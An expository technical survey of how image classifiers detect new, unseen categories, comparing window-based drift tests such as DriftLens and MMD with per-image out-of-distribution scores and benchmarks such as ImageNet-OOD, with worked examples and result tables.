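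This advantage disappears if the new images fall among the known ones, as the dogs did among the cats, because the new images then get the same confidences too. Nothing in training makes a network keep a feature, such as a footboard, that doesn't help separate its known labels. The difference can also be faint. A test over 1,280 directions has to distinguish a change in one direction from chance differences in all the others, so if the new category also lowers confidence, this test may need a larger window than a confidence test.

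### From animals to plants

Parijat Dube and Eitan Farchi of IBM tried this approach in early 2020 on streams in which one broad category replaces another. According to *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers*, the follow-up they wrote with Samuel Ackerman, they first compared each batch of images with the batch before it and declared a change after five significant test results. Comparing neighbours suits a slow arrival badly, because each batch contains only slightly more of the new category than the last. The follow-up compares every batch with the training data instead:

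1. Average the embeddings of all training images, entry by entry.
2. Do the same for each new batch of 16 images.
3. Measure the distance between the two averages.
4. Pass the resulting numbers, one per batch, to a statistical test.

The team tried two distances. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two averages and ignores their length. Kullback–Leibler divergence treats each average as a set of proportions that add up to one. Suppose the training average for animals is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the average for plants is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). With a for the training average and b for the batch, a batch of plants has a divergence of

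D = Σ a_i · ln(a_i / b_i) = 0.6 · ln 3 + 0.3 · ln 1 + 0.1 · ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

D drops to about 0.13 if only half the images in the batch show plants, and to about 0.003, less than a hundredth of its full value, if only one of 16 does. D is therefore very small when a new category starts to appear gradually. Averaging can also hide a new category completely if its average embedding happens to match that of the old one, even if no single plant resembles an animal.

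The experiments compared the Mann–Whitney test and the change-point model on the 15 pairs of categories. The Mann–Whitney test checks whether the values from the latest 20 batches tend to rank higher or lower than those from the previous 20. The results below are for the gradual replacement, from batch 60 to batch 80. The last column gives the proportion of alarms that were false, averaged over the 15 streams.

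| Distance | Test | Mean delay in batches | False alarms as a share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | Mann–Whitney | 14.3 | 8.9% |
| Kullback–Leibler | Change-point model | 19.6 | 0% |
| Cosine | Mann–Whitney | 12.6 | 31.5% |
| Cosine | Change-point model | 18.1 | 0% |

These delays are all too long for early warning. The new category makes up n/21 of the nth batch on the ramp, so its share had reached 60% to 93% at the mean delay. About 80 images of the new category had arrived by the 14th batch, and about 160 by the 20th.

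The Mann–Whitney test's lead of five or six batches is partly luck. In the stream from plants to fungus, with Kullback–Leibler divergence, it raised an alarm in the first batch of the ramp, which contains an average of 0.76 new images. One changed batch out of 20 can hardly affect a test based on ranks, so this was almost certainly a false alarm that happened to coincide with the start of the ramp. If a detector raises many alarms, a few false ones will be counted as detections, which shortens its mean delay.

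When the new category replaced the old one suddenly, the Mann–Whitney test raised false alarms in more than half of the pairs with either distance, including 14 in one stream that switched from plants to animals. In the gradual experiments it raised at most one for that pair, although the first 59 batches contained only plants in both cases. The delays are all whole numbers, which suggests that the team ran each pair only once, so the results for individual pairs are unreliable.

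The change-point model took six to eight batches to detect each sudden replacement, whichever categories were involved. The delay probably varies so little because the version used here applies the Cramér–von Mises test, which depends only on the order of the values. Once every plant batch is further from the training average than every animal batch, the size of the gap doesn't affect the result. Each batch counts as a single observation, so seven batches use 112 images. A test on one distance per image might have needed fewer.

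### Reduce the dimensions, then test

Averaging a batch discards much of the information in it. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) had already compared several methods that keep more. These detectors reduce each image to a short vector and then run a two-sample test on the vectors. The vectors came from principal components, random projections, autoencoders (networks that compress an image into a few numbers), or the classifier's own softmax outputs for all labels.

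They ran the two-sample test in two ways. The simpler way applies Kolmogorov–Smirnov to each entry of the vector separately and divides the significance level by the number of entries. For ten softmax outputs and a 5% level, at least one output must differ at the 0.5% level. The other way uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole vectors. It starts from a similarity between two vectors,

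k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ is the median distance between the images. Then

MMD² = (mean similarity within the baseline) + (mean similarity within the window) − 2 · (mean similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the mean similarities within each set and between the two sets are about equal, and MMD² is near zero. If the mean similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. To check whether that could be chance, the test pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large.

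When a new category joins unchanged old ones, the underlying MMD² is exactly proportional to p², where p is the new category's share of images. A category that would give an MMD² of 0.2 if it replaced all the old ones gives 0.002 at a share of 10%. The MMD² expected by chance is inversely proportional to the number of images, so the 1/p² rule for sample size applies to this test too.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. Across all the simulated shifts, separate tests on the softmax outputs did best, detecting 47% of cases with 100 production images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The best version of MMD used an untrained autoencoder and detected 43% with 100 images and 61% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did as well as joint ones despite the strict correction. With 100 images, the softmax tests detected 64% of shifts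 that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected 10% of the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that outlier detection might work better when a shift affects so few images.

None of the shifts in the study adds a category. Most alter the images with noise, rotation or adversarial changes. The "knock-out" shift removes some or all images of class 0, and another keeps only class 0. Two more use different data for the same categories, such as digits from another collection or the same objects photographed from other angles. Knock-out is the closest to a new category because a two-sample test gives the same answer if the two sets are swapped. Detecting that every zero has disappeared from production is therefore equivalent to detecting that zeros make up about 10% of production images when the baseline has none. Knock-out was hard to detect. The detection rate was 7% with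 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000, though these figures average over cases that removed as little as a tenth of the zeros. A new category could be even harder to detect, since this classifier had learned the digit 0 and had an output for it.

The good result for softmax outputs doesn't show whether confidence or embeddings work better for new categories, because Rabanser and colleagues didn't test the classifier's embeddings, and the full set of softmax outputs contains more information than the highest one alone. They acknowledge that images can change without changing the distribution of the reduced vectors, but expect this to be very rare unless someone causes it deliberately. The example of the dogs among the cats shows that this expectation is too optimistic for new categories, though it may be correct for noise and rotation.

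They also found an unexpected significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference didn't harm the classifier. With enough images, a two-sample test will flag even differences that don't matter to operators.

### How DriftLens works

Greco and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Turin designed the detector DriftLens for classifiers of images, text and sound, and published the journal version in October 2025. DriftLens summarises embeddings by their average and spread, both for the whole window and for each predicted label.

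1. Run the training images through the classifier and store their embeddings and predicted labels.
2. Compress the embeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the baseline varies most. DriftLens keeps 150 directions for the whole set and, in separate compressions, 75 for the images under each predicted label.
3. Fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional bell curve, to each group. It consists of a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings spread in each direction and which entries vary together. A classifier with six labels needs seven Gaussians.
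4. Draw 10,000 random windows from held-out test images, with replacement, and measure how far each one lies from the baseline. Discard the largest 1% of the distances and use the largest remaining one as the threshold. Each label gets its own threshold in the same way.
5. After deployment, compress each production window in the same directions and raise an alarm if its distance exceeds the threshold.

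The compression in step 2 is necessary because a covariance matrix needs at least as many independent images as it has dimensions. But the compression keeps directions chosen from the baseline alone, so it may discard a direction that separates scooters from known road users if known road users hardly vary along it.

The distance in steps 4 and 5 is the Fréchet distance between two Gaussians, b for the baseline and w for the window:

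FDD(b, w) = ‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr( Σ_b + Σ_w − 2 (Σ_b Σ_w)^(1/2) )

Tr stands for the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. In one dimension the formula reduces to

FDD = (μ_b − μ_w)² + (σ_b − σ_w)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose known road users have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and scooters have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. At a scooter share of p, the window's mean is 3p and its variance is 1 + 9p(1 − p). For p = 10% that gives a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.345, so

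FDD = 0.3² + 0.345² ≈ 0.21

Here the wider spread contributes more to the distance than the shift in the mean does. The distance is about 0.060 at a share of 5% and about 0.011 at 2%. Chance alone produces a distance above roughly 0.007 in 1% of windows of 1,000 ordinary images. In this example, DriftLens would therefore almost always detect a 5% share and usually a 2% share. In real windows, chance differences accumulate over 150 directions, which raises the threshold.

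The target false alarm rate in Step 4 is 1% of windows. A camera that records 10,000 road users a day fills ten windows of 1,000, so it would produce a false alarm about every ten days. If the operator also acts on the thresholds for six separate labels, the chance of a false alarm in each window could rise to nearly 7%.

### New digits, the sea and trucks

Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of data and classifier, six of which involve images of an unseen class. The new categories were the digits 8 and 9 in MNIST, the sea in a collection of landscapes and streets, and trucks in STL-10, a set of everyday animals and vehicles. They trained two networks on each of these datasets, a vision transformer (ViT) and the older VGG16.

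The experiment compared DriftLens with four tests from the open-source library Alibi Detect, all applied to the same embeddings: MMD, Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS), Cramér–von Mises (CvM) and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which directly estimates the difference between two densities. The table gives results for windows of 1,000 images. The three numbers in each cell are the percentage of windows flagged when the new category was absent (the false-alarm rate), when it made up 5% of the images, and when it made up 10%.

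| New category, network | DriftLens | MMD | KS | LSDD | CvM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9, ViT | 0 / 43 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 64 | 0 / 7 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 3 / 100 |
| 8 and 9, VGG16 | 0 / 0 / 86 | 0 / 1 / 72 | 0 / 1 / 36 | 3 / 5 / 28 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Sea, ViT | 4 / 75 / 100 | 0 / 1 / 97 | 1 / 15 / 99 | 0 / 1 / 49 | 0 / 20 / 99 |
| Sea, VGG16 | 7 / 31 / 98 | 1 / 10 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 4 / 3 / 7 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
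| Truck, ViT | 2 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 10 / 100 | 60 / 99 / 100 | 0 / 9 / 100 | 76 / 100 / 100 |
| Truck, VGG16 | 0 / 7 / 70 | 0 / 7 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 41 | 3 / 1 / 49 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

With the vision transformer's embeddings, DriftLens was clearly the best test when the new category made up 5% of a window. With VGG16's embeddings it lost most of its lead, and MMD detected trucks more reliably. In several cases the choice of network mattered more than the choice of test. When trucks made up 5% of a window, DriftLens flagged every such window using the transformer's embeddings, but only 7% of them using VGG16's. The transformer was also the more accurate classifier, but the networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

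Part of DriftLens's advantage comes from how it sets its thresholds. The Alibi Detect tests compared each window with the training images at a nominal 5% significance level. But a network has fitted its training images, so their embeddings probably differ a little from those of any new image, even one from a familiar category. A larger window makes that difference easier to detect. On the truck data with the transformer, KS raised false alarms in 3% of clean windows with 250 images, 18% with 500, and 60% with 1,000. If the baseline and the clean windows came from the same distribution, the rate would stay near or below 5% at every size. DriftLens avoids this problem by deriving its thresholds from held-out images. Using held-out images as the baseline for KS, or setting its threshold by resampling as DriftLens does, would probably remove most of its false alarms.

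CvM seems to fail differently with VGG16, where it flagged every clean window at every size. This may be because many VGG16 features are exactly zero for most images, which produces far more ties than the test is designed to handle. Most of the other tests raised almost no false alarms at a nominal 5% rate, so they were stricter than necessary and probably missed more as a result. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same measured false-alarm rate.

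DriftLens did not always meet its target false-alarm rate of 1% either. In the sea experiment, it raised false alarms in 4% to 7% of clean windows, depending on the network and window size. Its 10,000 calibration windows are all drawn from the same 4,000 test images, so they show how much random draws from those images vary, but not how much a different set of images would differ. A smaller baseline also led to more false alarms. On the truck data, using only 80% of the 5,850 training images raised the rate from 3% to 28%. Greco and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a poorer baseline should also increase the distances in step 4 and so raise the threshold.

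Larger windows reduced the gap between the detectors. With the transformer and a 5% share of new digits, DriftLens flagged 13% of windows of 500 images, 43% at 1,000 and 85% at 2,000. KS flagged 1%, 7% and 84%. Detection was again much worse with VGG16, where DriftLens missed every window at a 5% share, even with 2,000 images. Greco and colleagues did not test shares between zero and 5%. Since the Fréchet distance also shrinks roughly as p² at small shares, a detector that needs 1,000 images at 5% would need about 25,000 at 1%.

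Like confidence monitors, embedding tests respond strongly to damaged images. In another experiment, Greco and colleagues used a transformer trained on all ten STL-10 categories and blurred a circular patch covering 5% of the pixels in every image. MMD flagged every window of 250 blurred images. When trucks were a new category and made up 5% of the images, it flagged no windows of that size. The comparison is uneven because the blur affected every image, while trucks made up only one in twenty.

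### Finding out what changed

Measuring the distance separately for each label helps narrow down the cause. When sea images appeared, the distances for "glacier" and "mountain" rose most, and the distance for "forest" hardly changed. Truck images mainly affected the distances for "ship", "car" and "airplane". Greco and colleagues suggest that the classifier labeled some trucks as "ship" because the backgrounds were similar.

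As with confidence, an alarm for the whole window but not for any single label would be a sign of ordinary label shift. Greco and colleagues did not test this because they kept the known categories equally common in every image window. They list unbalanced streams as future work.

DriftLens shows an operator what is new by dividing the images under a label into clusters and displaying those nearest each cluster's centre. Under "glacier", one cluster showed glaciers and the other showed the sea. The paper measures success by purity, the proportion of images that belong to their cluster's majority type, either new or known. Purity ranged from 73% to 92% for the labels examined. This measure overstates success, because if 85% of the images under a label are known, even a random division scores at least 85%. For "ship", purity fell from 87% to 79% as the share of trucks rose from 10% to 20%,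 as one would expect if the clusters only partly separated trucks from ships. The displayed images are more useful evidence, since an operator who sees trucks under "ship" will know that the classifier is mislabelling trucks.

Rabanser and colleagues had tried to find typical new images another way, by training a second classifier to tell baseline images from production images and picking those it most confidently assigned to production. A person could then label these images and check whether the original classifier got them right. The method was a weak detector with 100 images or fewer, but needed far fewer labels than checking the whole stream.

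### Speed and other distances

DriftLens made each decision in at most 0.2 seconds on a 2020 laptop, at least five times faster than the other four tests, even with 500,000 baseline images and windows of 10,000. After setup it needs only the stored means and covariances, whereas MMD compares every image with every other. These times exclude computing the embeddings, which the classifier does anyway. Greco and colleagues shrank the baselines for MMD and LSDD to keep each decision under 30 seconds, which may have made those tests less accurate. The street camera in the running example would not need such a limit, because it takes more than two hours to collect 1,000 road users.

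The choice of distance matters more than the speed. Greco and colleagues replaced the Fréchet distance with four others computed from the same means and covariances. When sea images made up 5% of each 1,000-image window, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to the usual spread, flagged every window and raised no false alarms. The Fréchet distance flagged 75% of these windows and raised false alarms on 4% of clean ones. Kullback–Leibler divergence flagged almost nothing even when the share was 20%, probably because 1,000 images are too few for a stable estimate. The Fréchet distance did better overall because the alternatives raised alarms on nearly every clean window in one of the text datasets. The results don't show that the Fréchet distance is the best choice for images alone.

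### The same categories in a different style

The newest comparison, by Almansour and Tonguz (November 2026), covers only familiar categories, in aerial photographs from two other collections. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of them. The CvM test from Alibi Detect flagged most windows of that collection even with 16 images per window, while the Hellinger distance test from the NannyML library needed larger windows.

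This experiment is close to the control that the animal and plant streams lacked. It shows that embedding tests can raise alarms on familiar categories when the images come from another source, so style rather than plants may have triggered some of the alarms in those streams. DriftLens's tests are better in this respect because the new and known images came from the same collection.

In their main results for the window tests, Almansour and Tonguz give the share of shifted windows that each detector flagged, but no false-alarm rates. This gap is especially serious for CvM, because the same library's version of CvM flagged every clean window of VGG16 embeddings in the DriftLens experiments. Almansour and Tonguz also found that the KS test ran faster in Alibi Detect than in NannyML, so running times depend on the software as well as the method.

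### Small windows, many labels and the Gaussian assumption

Windows of 16 to 64 images are too small for DriftLens with its usual settings, because it estimates a covariance matrix in 150 dimensions, which requires at least 150 images. An operator could keep fewer dimensions, but might then lose the one that separates scooters from pedestrians.

The limit is tighter for the separate labels. Greco and colleagues advise keeping no more directions per label than the number of images expected for that label in each window. With nine known labels and windows of 250 images, that is about 28, yet their experiments kept 75 directions. With 1,000 labels, as in ImageNet, 75 directions would require windows of 75,000 images, more than a week of pictures from the street camera. The image classifiers in their tests on unseen classes had at most nine labels, so it is an open question how well the method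 works with hundreds.

More known categories also make it harder to detect a new one from the window as a whole, because they widen the baseline. In the one-dimensional example, scooters lay three units from a baseline with a standard deviation of 1. At a 5% share, the distance was 0.060, above the threshold of 0.007. If additional categories widened the baseline to a standard deviation of 3, the same share of scooters would give a distance of about 0.02 and the threshold would rise to about 0.07, so most windows would not trigger an alarm.

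The Fréchet distance also misses any new category that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, because its Gaussian assumption reduces the embeddings to those two statistics. Suppose two known categories form tight clusters at −1 and +1, with half the images each. Together they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a new category is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected distance is zero whatever share of the images it makes up, even though the new images fill the empty space between the clusters. A KS test would detect them in a large enough window.

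Fitting a separate Gaussian to each label can close much of this gap. If the classifier gives every image above 0 the same label, the new images with that label have a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while the known ones all lie close to 1. Even a modest share of new images would visibly widen that label's distribution. But this works only if each label has enough images in the window, which is hardest to achieve when the classifier has many categories.

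## Benchmarks that judge one image at a time

A window test can only add up differences that appear in its scores. Most research on new categories evaluates only the scores, by measuring how well they separate a single new image from a single known one.

### Four scores and their origins

The work began with open-set recognition. In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues named the danger of labelling images far from anything in the training data "open-space risk". To reduce it, they put a boundary on both sides of a known category and treated images beyond either boundary as unknown. In 2016, Bendale and Boult extended the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output and moves probability to it when an image's raw scores are unusually far from the average for the chosen label.

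In the same year, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simpler baseline, the maximum softmax probability, which is what earlier sections call confidence. Kimin Lee and colleagues followed with the Mahalanobis score in 2018, Weitang Liu and colleagues with the energy score in 2020, and Yiyou Sun and colleagues with the nearest-neighbour score in 2022. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates scores based on the classifier's outputs, such as confidence and energy, from scores based on its embeddings. Other methods use generative models, for instance by measuring how badly the model reconstructs the image.

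Let s_k be the raw score for label k and h the embedding. Let μ_c be the average embedding of the training images in category c, and Σ the covariance matrix that all categories share.

- Maximum softmax probability: max_k exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j). A low value suggests a new category.
- Energy: −ln Σ_k exp(s_k). A high value suggests a new category.
- Mahalanobis distance, squared: min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c). A high value suggests a new category.
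- Nearest-neighbour distance: the distance from h to the k-th closest training embedding. A high value suggests a new category.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and its embeddings have two entries. The first entry is the raw score for "cyclist", and the second is the raw score for "pedestrian". Pedestrians cluster around (1, 4) and cyclists around (5, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each entry. The training images closest to the three test images below have embeddings (1, 5) and (0, 4), and k is 1.

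| Image | Embedding | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis, squared | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | (1, 4.5) | 0.97 | −4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scooter A | (−2, 1.5) | 0.97 | −1.5 | 61 | 3.2 |
| Scooter B | (1, 9) | 1.00 | −9.0 | 100 | 4.0 |

Confidence depends only on the gap between the raw scores, which is 3.5 for both the pedestrian and scooter A. Energy also depends on how high the raw scores are. Known images usually have high raw scores, so energy flags scooter A, whose raw scores are lower. Neither confidence nor energy flags scooter B, because its raw scores are more extreme than a real pedestrian's. The two distances flag both scooters, but no score in the table would flag a scooter whose embedding fell among the pedestrians.

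Mahalanobis++, a 2025 refinement by Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein, scales every embedding to length one before measuring the distance. This would make scooter B hard to distinguish from the pedestrians, because they lie in almost the same direction from the origin, but on real networks the scaling usually improves detection.

### How benchmarks choose their "new" categories

Researchers who study open-set recognition usually split the classes of a single dataset into known and new. They might train on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treat the other four as new. Cappio Borlino and colleagues split a set of textures the same way, with 23 known classes and 24 new ones. Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection more often train a network on CIFAR-10 and test it on house numbers, textures or landscapes from other datasets.

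Newer benchmarks grade new categories by how close they are to the known ones. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Wang and colleagues use, counts the steps between each candidate category and the 1,000 known ImageNet categories in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges concepts in a tree. The farthest candidates form an easy set and the nearest form a hard one. Bird species are graded by the visual attributes that new species share with known ones.

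When a classifier's known categories are birds, a new kind of bird is much harder to detect than an unrelated object. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and used the highest raw score, which is closely related to energy, to detect new categories. AUROC was 88.3% for the easy birds and 79.3% for the hard ones, compared with 94.0% and 82.2% for cars and 90.7% and 82.6% for aircraft.

A network that separates known birds has learned features such as beak shape, and for most of these features a new species has values similar to those of known birds. Wang and colleagues examined the strongest signals in successive layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Held-out classes from the same collection produced nearly the same early signals as known classes and differed only in later layers. Images of house numbers differed from the earliest layers because even their edges and textures are unlike those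 of the training images. But they looked more like known images in the later layers, so a score that uses only the end of the network does not always easily detect a category very unlike the known ones.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Besides AUROC, benchmarks usually report the false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known images, and FPR95 is the proportion of new images it also accepts. A "false positive" in this literature is therefore a missed new image, not a false alarm. The example score that flagged 60% of scooters and 5% of other road users has an FPR95 of 40%.

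*AOE* (2026) reports current results for plain confidence scores on small images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares older scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a model that matches images to texts. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues collected new categories that are very close to known ones.

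| Known categories | Detector | New categories | AUROC | FPR95 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | Close | 88.0% | 48.2% | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | Remote | 90.7% | 31.7% | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | Close | 80.3% | 54.8% | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | Remote | 77.8% | 58.7% | *AOE* |
| ImageNet | Confidence, ResNet-50 | Remote | 85.2% | 51.5% | *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* |
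| ImageNet | Energy, ResNet-50 | Remote | 89.5% | 38.4% | *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* |
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 | Remote | 74.3% | 62.9% | *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* |
| ImageNet | Image–text model | Close (NINCO) | 84.2% | 60.9% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet | Image–text model | Remote (textures) | 96.7% | 18.2% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
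| ImageNet | Relative Mahalanobis++, DINOv3-7B | Very close | – | 64.4% | Rozumnyi and colleagues |

Remote categories are easier to detect in most of these comparisons, though not with confidence scores on CIFAR-100. The averages also combine collections with very different results. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 89.8% on textures but only 63.7% on photographs of plants, though both are remote collections in the same benchmark.

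Rozumnyi and colleagues took their close categories from ImageNet. An earlier project had re-examined the 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 labels to 2,597 of them. Two annotators reviewed each of these, with a third when they disagreed. They kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the list, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Even with the best score, a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2% of these images. The lowest figure among the supervised classifiers was the 64.4% in the table, from a network with seven billion parameters. Human labellers had already mislabelled every image, so the set is harder than an average new category. It may still be a fair guide to how classifiers handle scooter riders, who look very much like pedestrians.

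These figures can be used directly in the sample-size formula for windows. Energy detects about 62% of new images from remote categories, similar to the rate in the scooter example, which required 126 images at a new-class share of 10%. The best supervised result on the very close categories is 35.6%, for which the formula gives about 370 images at a 10% share and 8,100 at 2%.

Some published gains are overstated because researchers fitted their detector on examples of the new data and, as is usual, tested it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, held out the entire collection instead. On ImageNet, a linear detector fitted to the embeddings had an AUROC of 98.9% under the usual test and 91.7% on a collection it had never seen. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 94.5% and 74.7%, and a score that needed no fitting reached 80.8%. The detector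 had mostly learned to recognise a particular collection. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not cause this problem. An operator has no scooter pictures to fit on before scooters arrive, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

### Removing style and overlap: ImageNet-OOD

Besides differing from the training images in style, a collection of new categories may contain pictures of known ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to avoid both problems. They took every new image from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains the 1,000 known categories, because the same process had produced both sets of photographs. Then they removed four kinds of candidate category:

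1. The known categories and all their broader and narrower terms in WordNet. A "frozen dessert" may be an ice cream, which is already on the list.
2. All living things, because everyday and biological terms do not line up in WordNet. "Herbivore" includes pictures of cattle, but the tree does not connect the two terms.
3. Categories that a classifier might reasonably treat as a variety of a known one. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and for that network a cat is just another animal.
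4. Categories that people confuse with a known one in photographs, such as violas and violins.

The last step took 20 hours of manual selection, and removing mislabelled pictures took another six. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 categories. It contains no new kinds of bird to distinguish from known ones, because the second step excludes them.

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the AUROC for five of the scores. ViM combines embeddings with raw scores. The known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns of results and known objects in an unusual style in the last two. A good detector of new categories should still rate the images in an unusual style as more familiar than the new objects.

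| Score | New categories from another source | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against artistic renditions of known objects | ImageNet-OOD against sketches of known objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

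The advantage of energy and ViM over plain confidence disappeared when the new images had the same style as the old ones. None of the nine scores beat confidence by as much as one percentage point on ImageNet-OOD. On all nine, sketches and artistic renditions of known objects scored as more unfamiliar, on average, than photographs of new objects. With the nearest-neighbour score, this happened in about 74% of the pairs that matched a sketch of a known object with a photograph of a new one.

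Zooming in on a photograph can change how familiar it is rated. Yang and colleagues did this with a picture of an ostrich, a known category. The classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence for 95% of the new images. ViM, however, ranked the ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the new images before the zoom and only 62% afterwards. This is one picture, chosen as an illustration, but a test on untrained networks also suggests that scores can respond to changes unrelated to category. A network with random weights has learned no categories, so its scores should not rank any kind of image as more familiar than another. Several scores nevertheless rated blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD they stayed near 50%, the level expected by chance.

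### Do better classifiers notice more?

Wang and colleagues also separated the two kinds of change, but they counted detecting a change of style as a success. This explains their apparent disagreement with Yang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues recommend energy and the highest raw score because these did best across their benchmarks. On artistic renditions, the highest raw score had an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 80.5% for confidence. On new categories from ImageNet and the bird collection, it averaged 80.74%, compared with 80.68% for confidence. Almost all of the advantage came from style, so an operator who cares only about new categories gains very little by switching from confidence to the highest raw score.

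Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that the classifier matters more than the score used to detect new categories. Across architectures and training methods, networks that classified known categories more accurately were also better at recognising that an image belonged to none of them. Vaze and colleagues improved this accuracy, and the network's highest raw score then detected new categories as well as the best specialised methods of the time.

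Later evidence partly supports this. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues compared 54 networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Among the weak and middling networks, the AUROC of confidence rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the results scattered, partly because of the pretraining overlap described earlier. Wang and colleagues report a positive relation on small collections and an inverse one on large ones, though they compared only a few training methods. Improving a poor classifier is therefore a sensible first step, but raising a strong one's accuracy by another point may not improve detection.

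Another approach, Outlier Exposure, adds a large set of miscellaneous images of unfamiliar things to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all labels for each of them. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Wang and colleagues found that this raised the average AUROC on remote collections from 94.4% to 98.6%. On eight larger tests with new categories, it lowered the average from 84% to 81% when the extra images were photographs of places, and to 74% when they were general web photographs. Detection improved as the extra images became more similar to the new ones in the test, and on the small benchmarks the two were close.

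### Are the scores answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the formulas can fix scores based on embeddings or confidence, because neither kind measures whether an image belongs to a new category. An embedding score measures whether the image's features are far from those of the training images, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label fits.

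A classifier can have low confidence on images of known categories. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the dataset's categories, so more than one label is correct and the network's confidence is split between them. When Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could separate such photographs from those in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. Classifiers can also be highly confident on images of new categories. A small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was as confident on pictures of striped textures as on known objects. Across 14 networks and three collections of new images, confidence scores had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

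For embeddings, the study trained a linear classifier on both known and new images, which no real detector could do, and treated its remaining errors as unavoidable. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, trained on internet-scale data, these errors put more than 5% of the AUROC out of reach on ImageNet-OOD. The study then restricted the Mahalanobis score to the embedding directions that best revealed the new images. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, so much of the needed information was present but obscured by irrelevant directions. However, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants.

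Adding a label for "anything else" did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither category, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A linear classifier made the supposedly unavoidable errors, and a more flexible one might make fewer. The linear classifier was also trained and tested on the same collection, so by Lee and Kang's argument, part of its advantage over real detectors came from recognising that collection.

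Li and colleagues want methods that directly estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. But that probability depends on what the new images look like, and the learnability results described earlier show that this can't be learned from known images alone without further assumptions. Any replacement would face the same obstacle. One obvious candidate is a generative model, which can learn how probable an image is among known ones, but Li and colleagues show that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures.

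The "familiarity hypothesis", proposed by Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer in 2022, explains why the substitute questions often work anyway. It holds that networks respond to the absence of features they know rather than to the presence of something new. That absence helps identify a new object with few of the known features, but is little help with one that has most of them.

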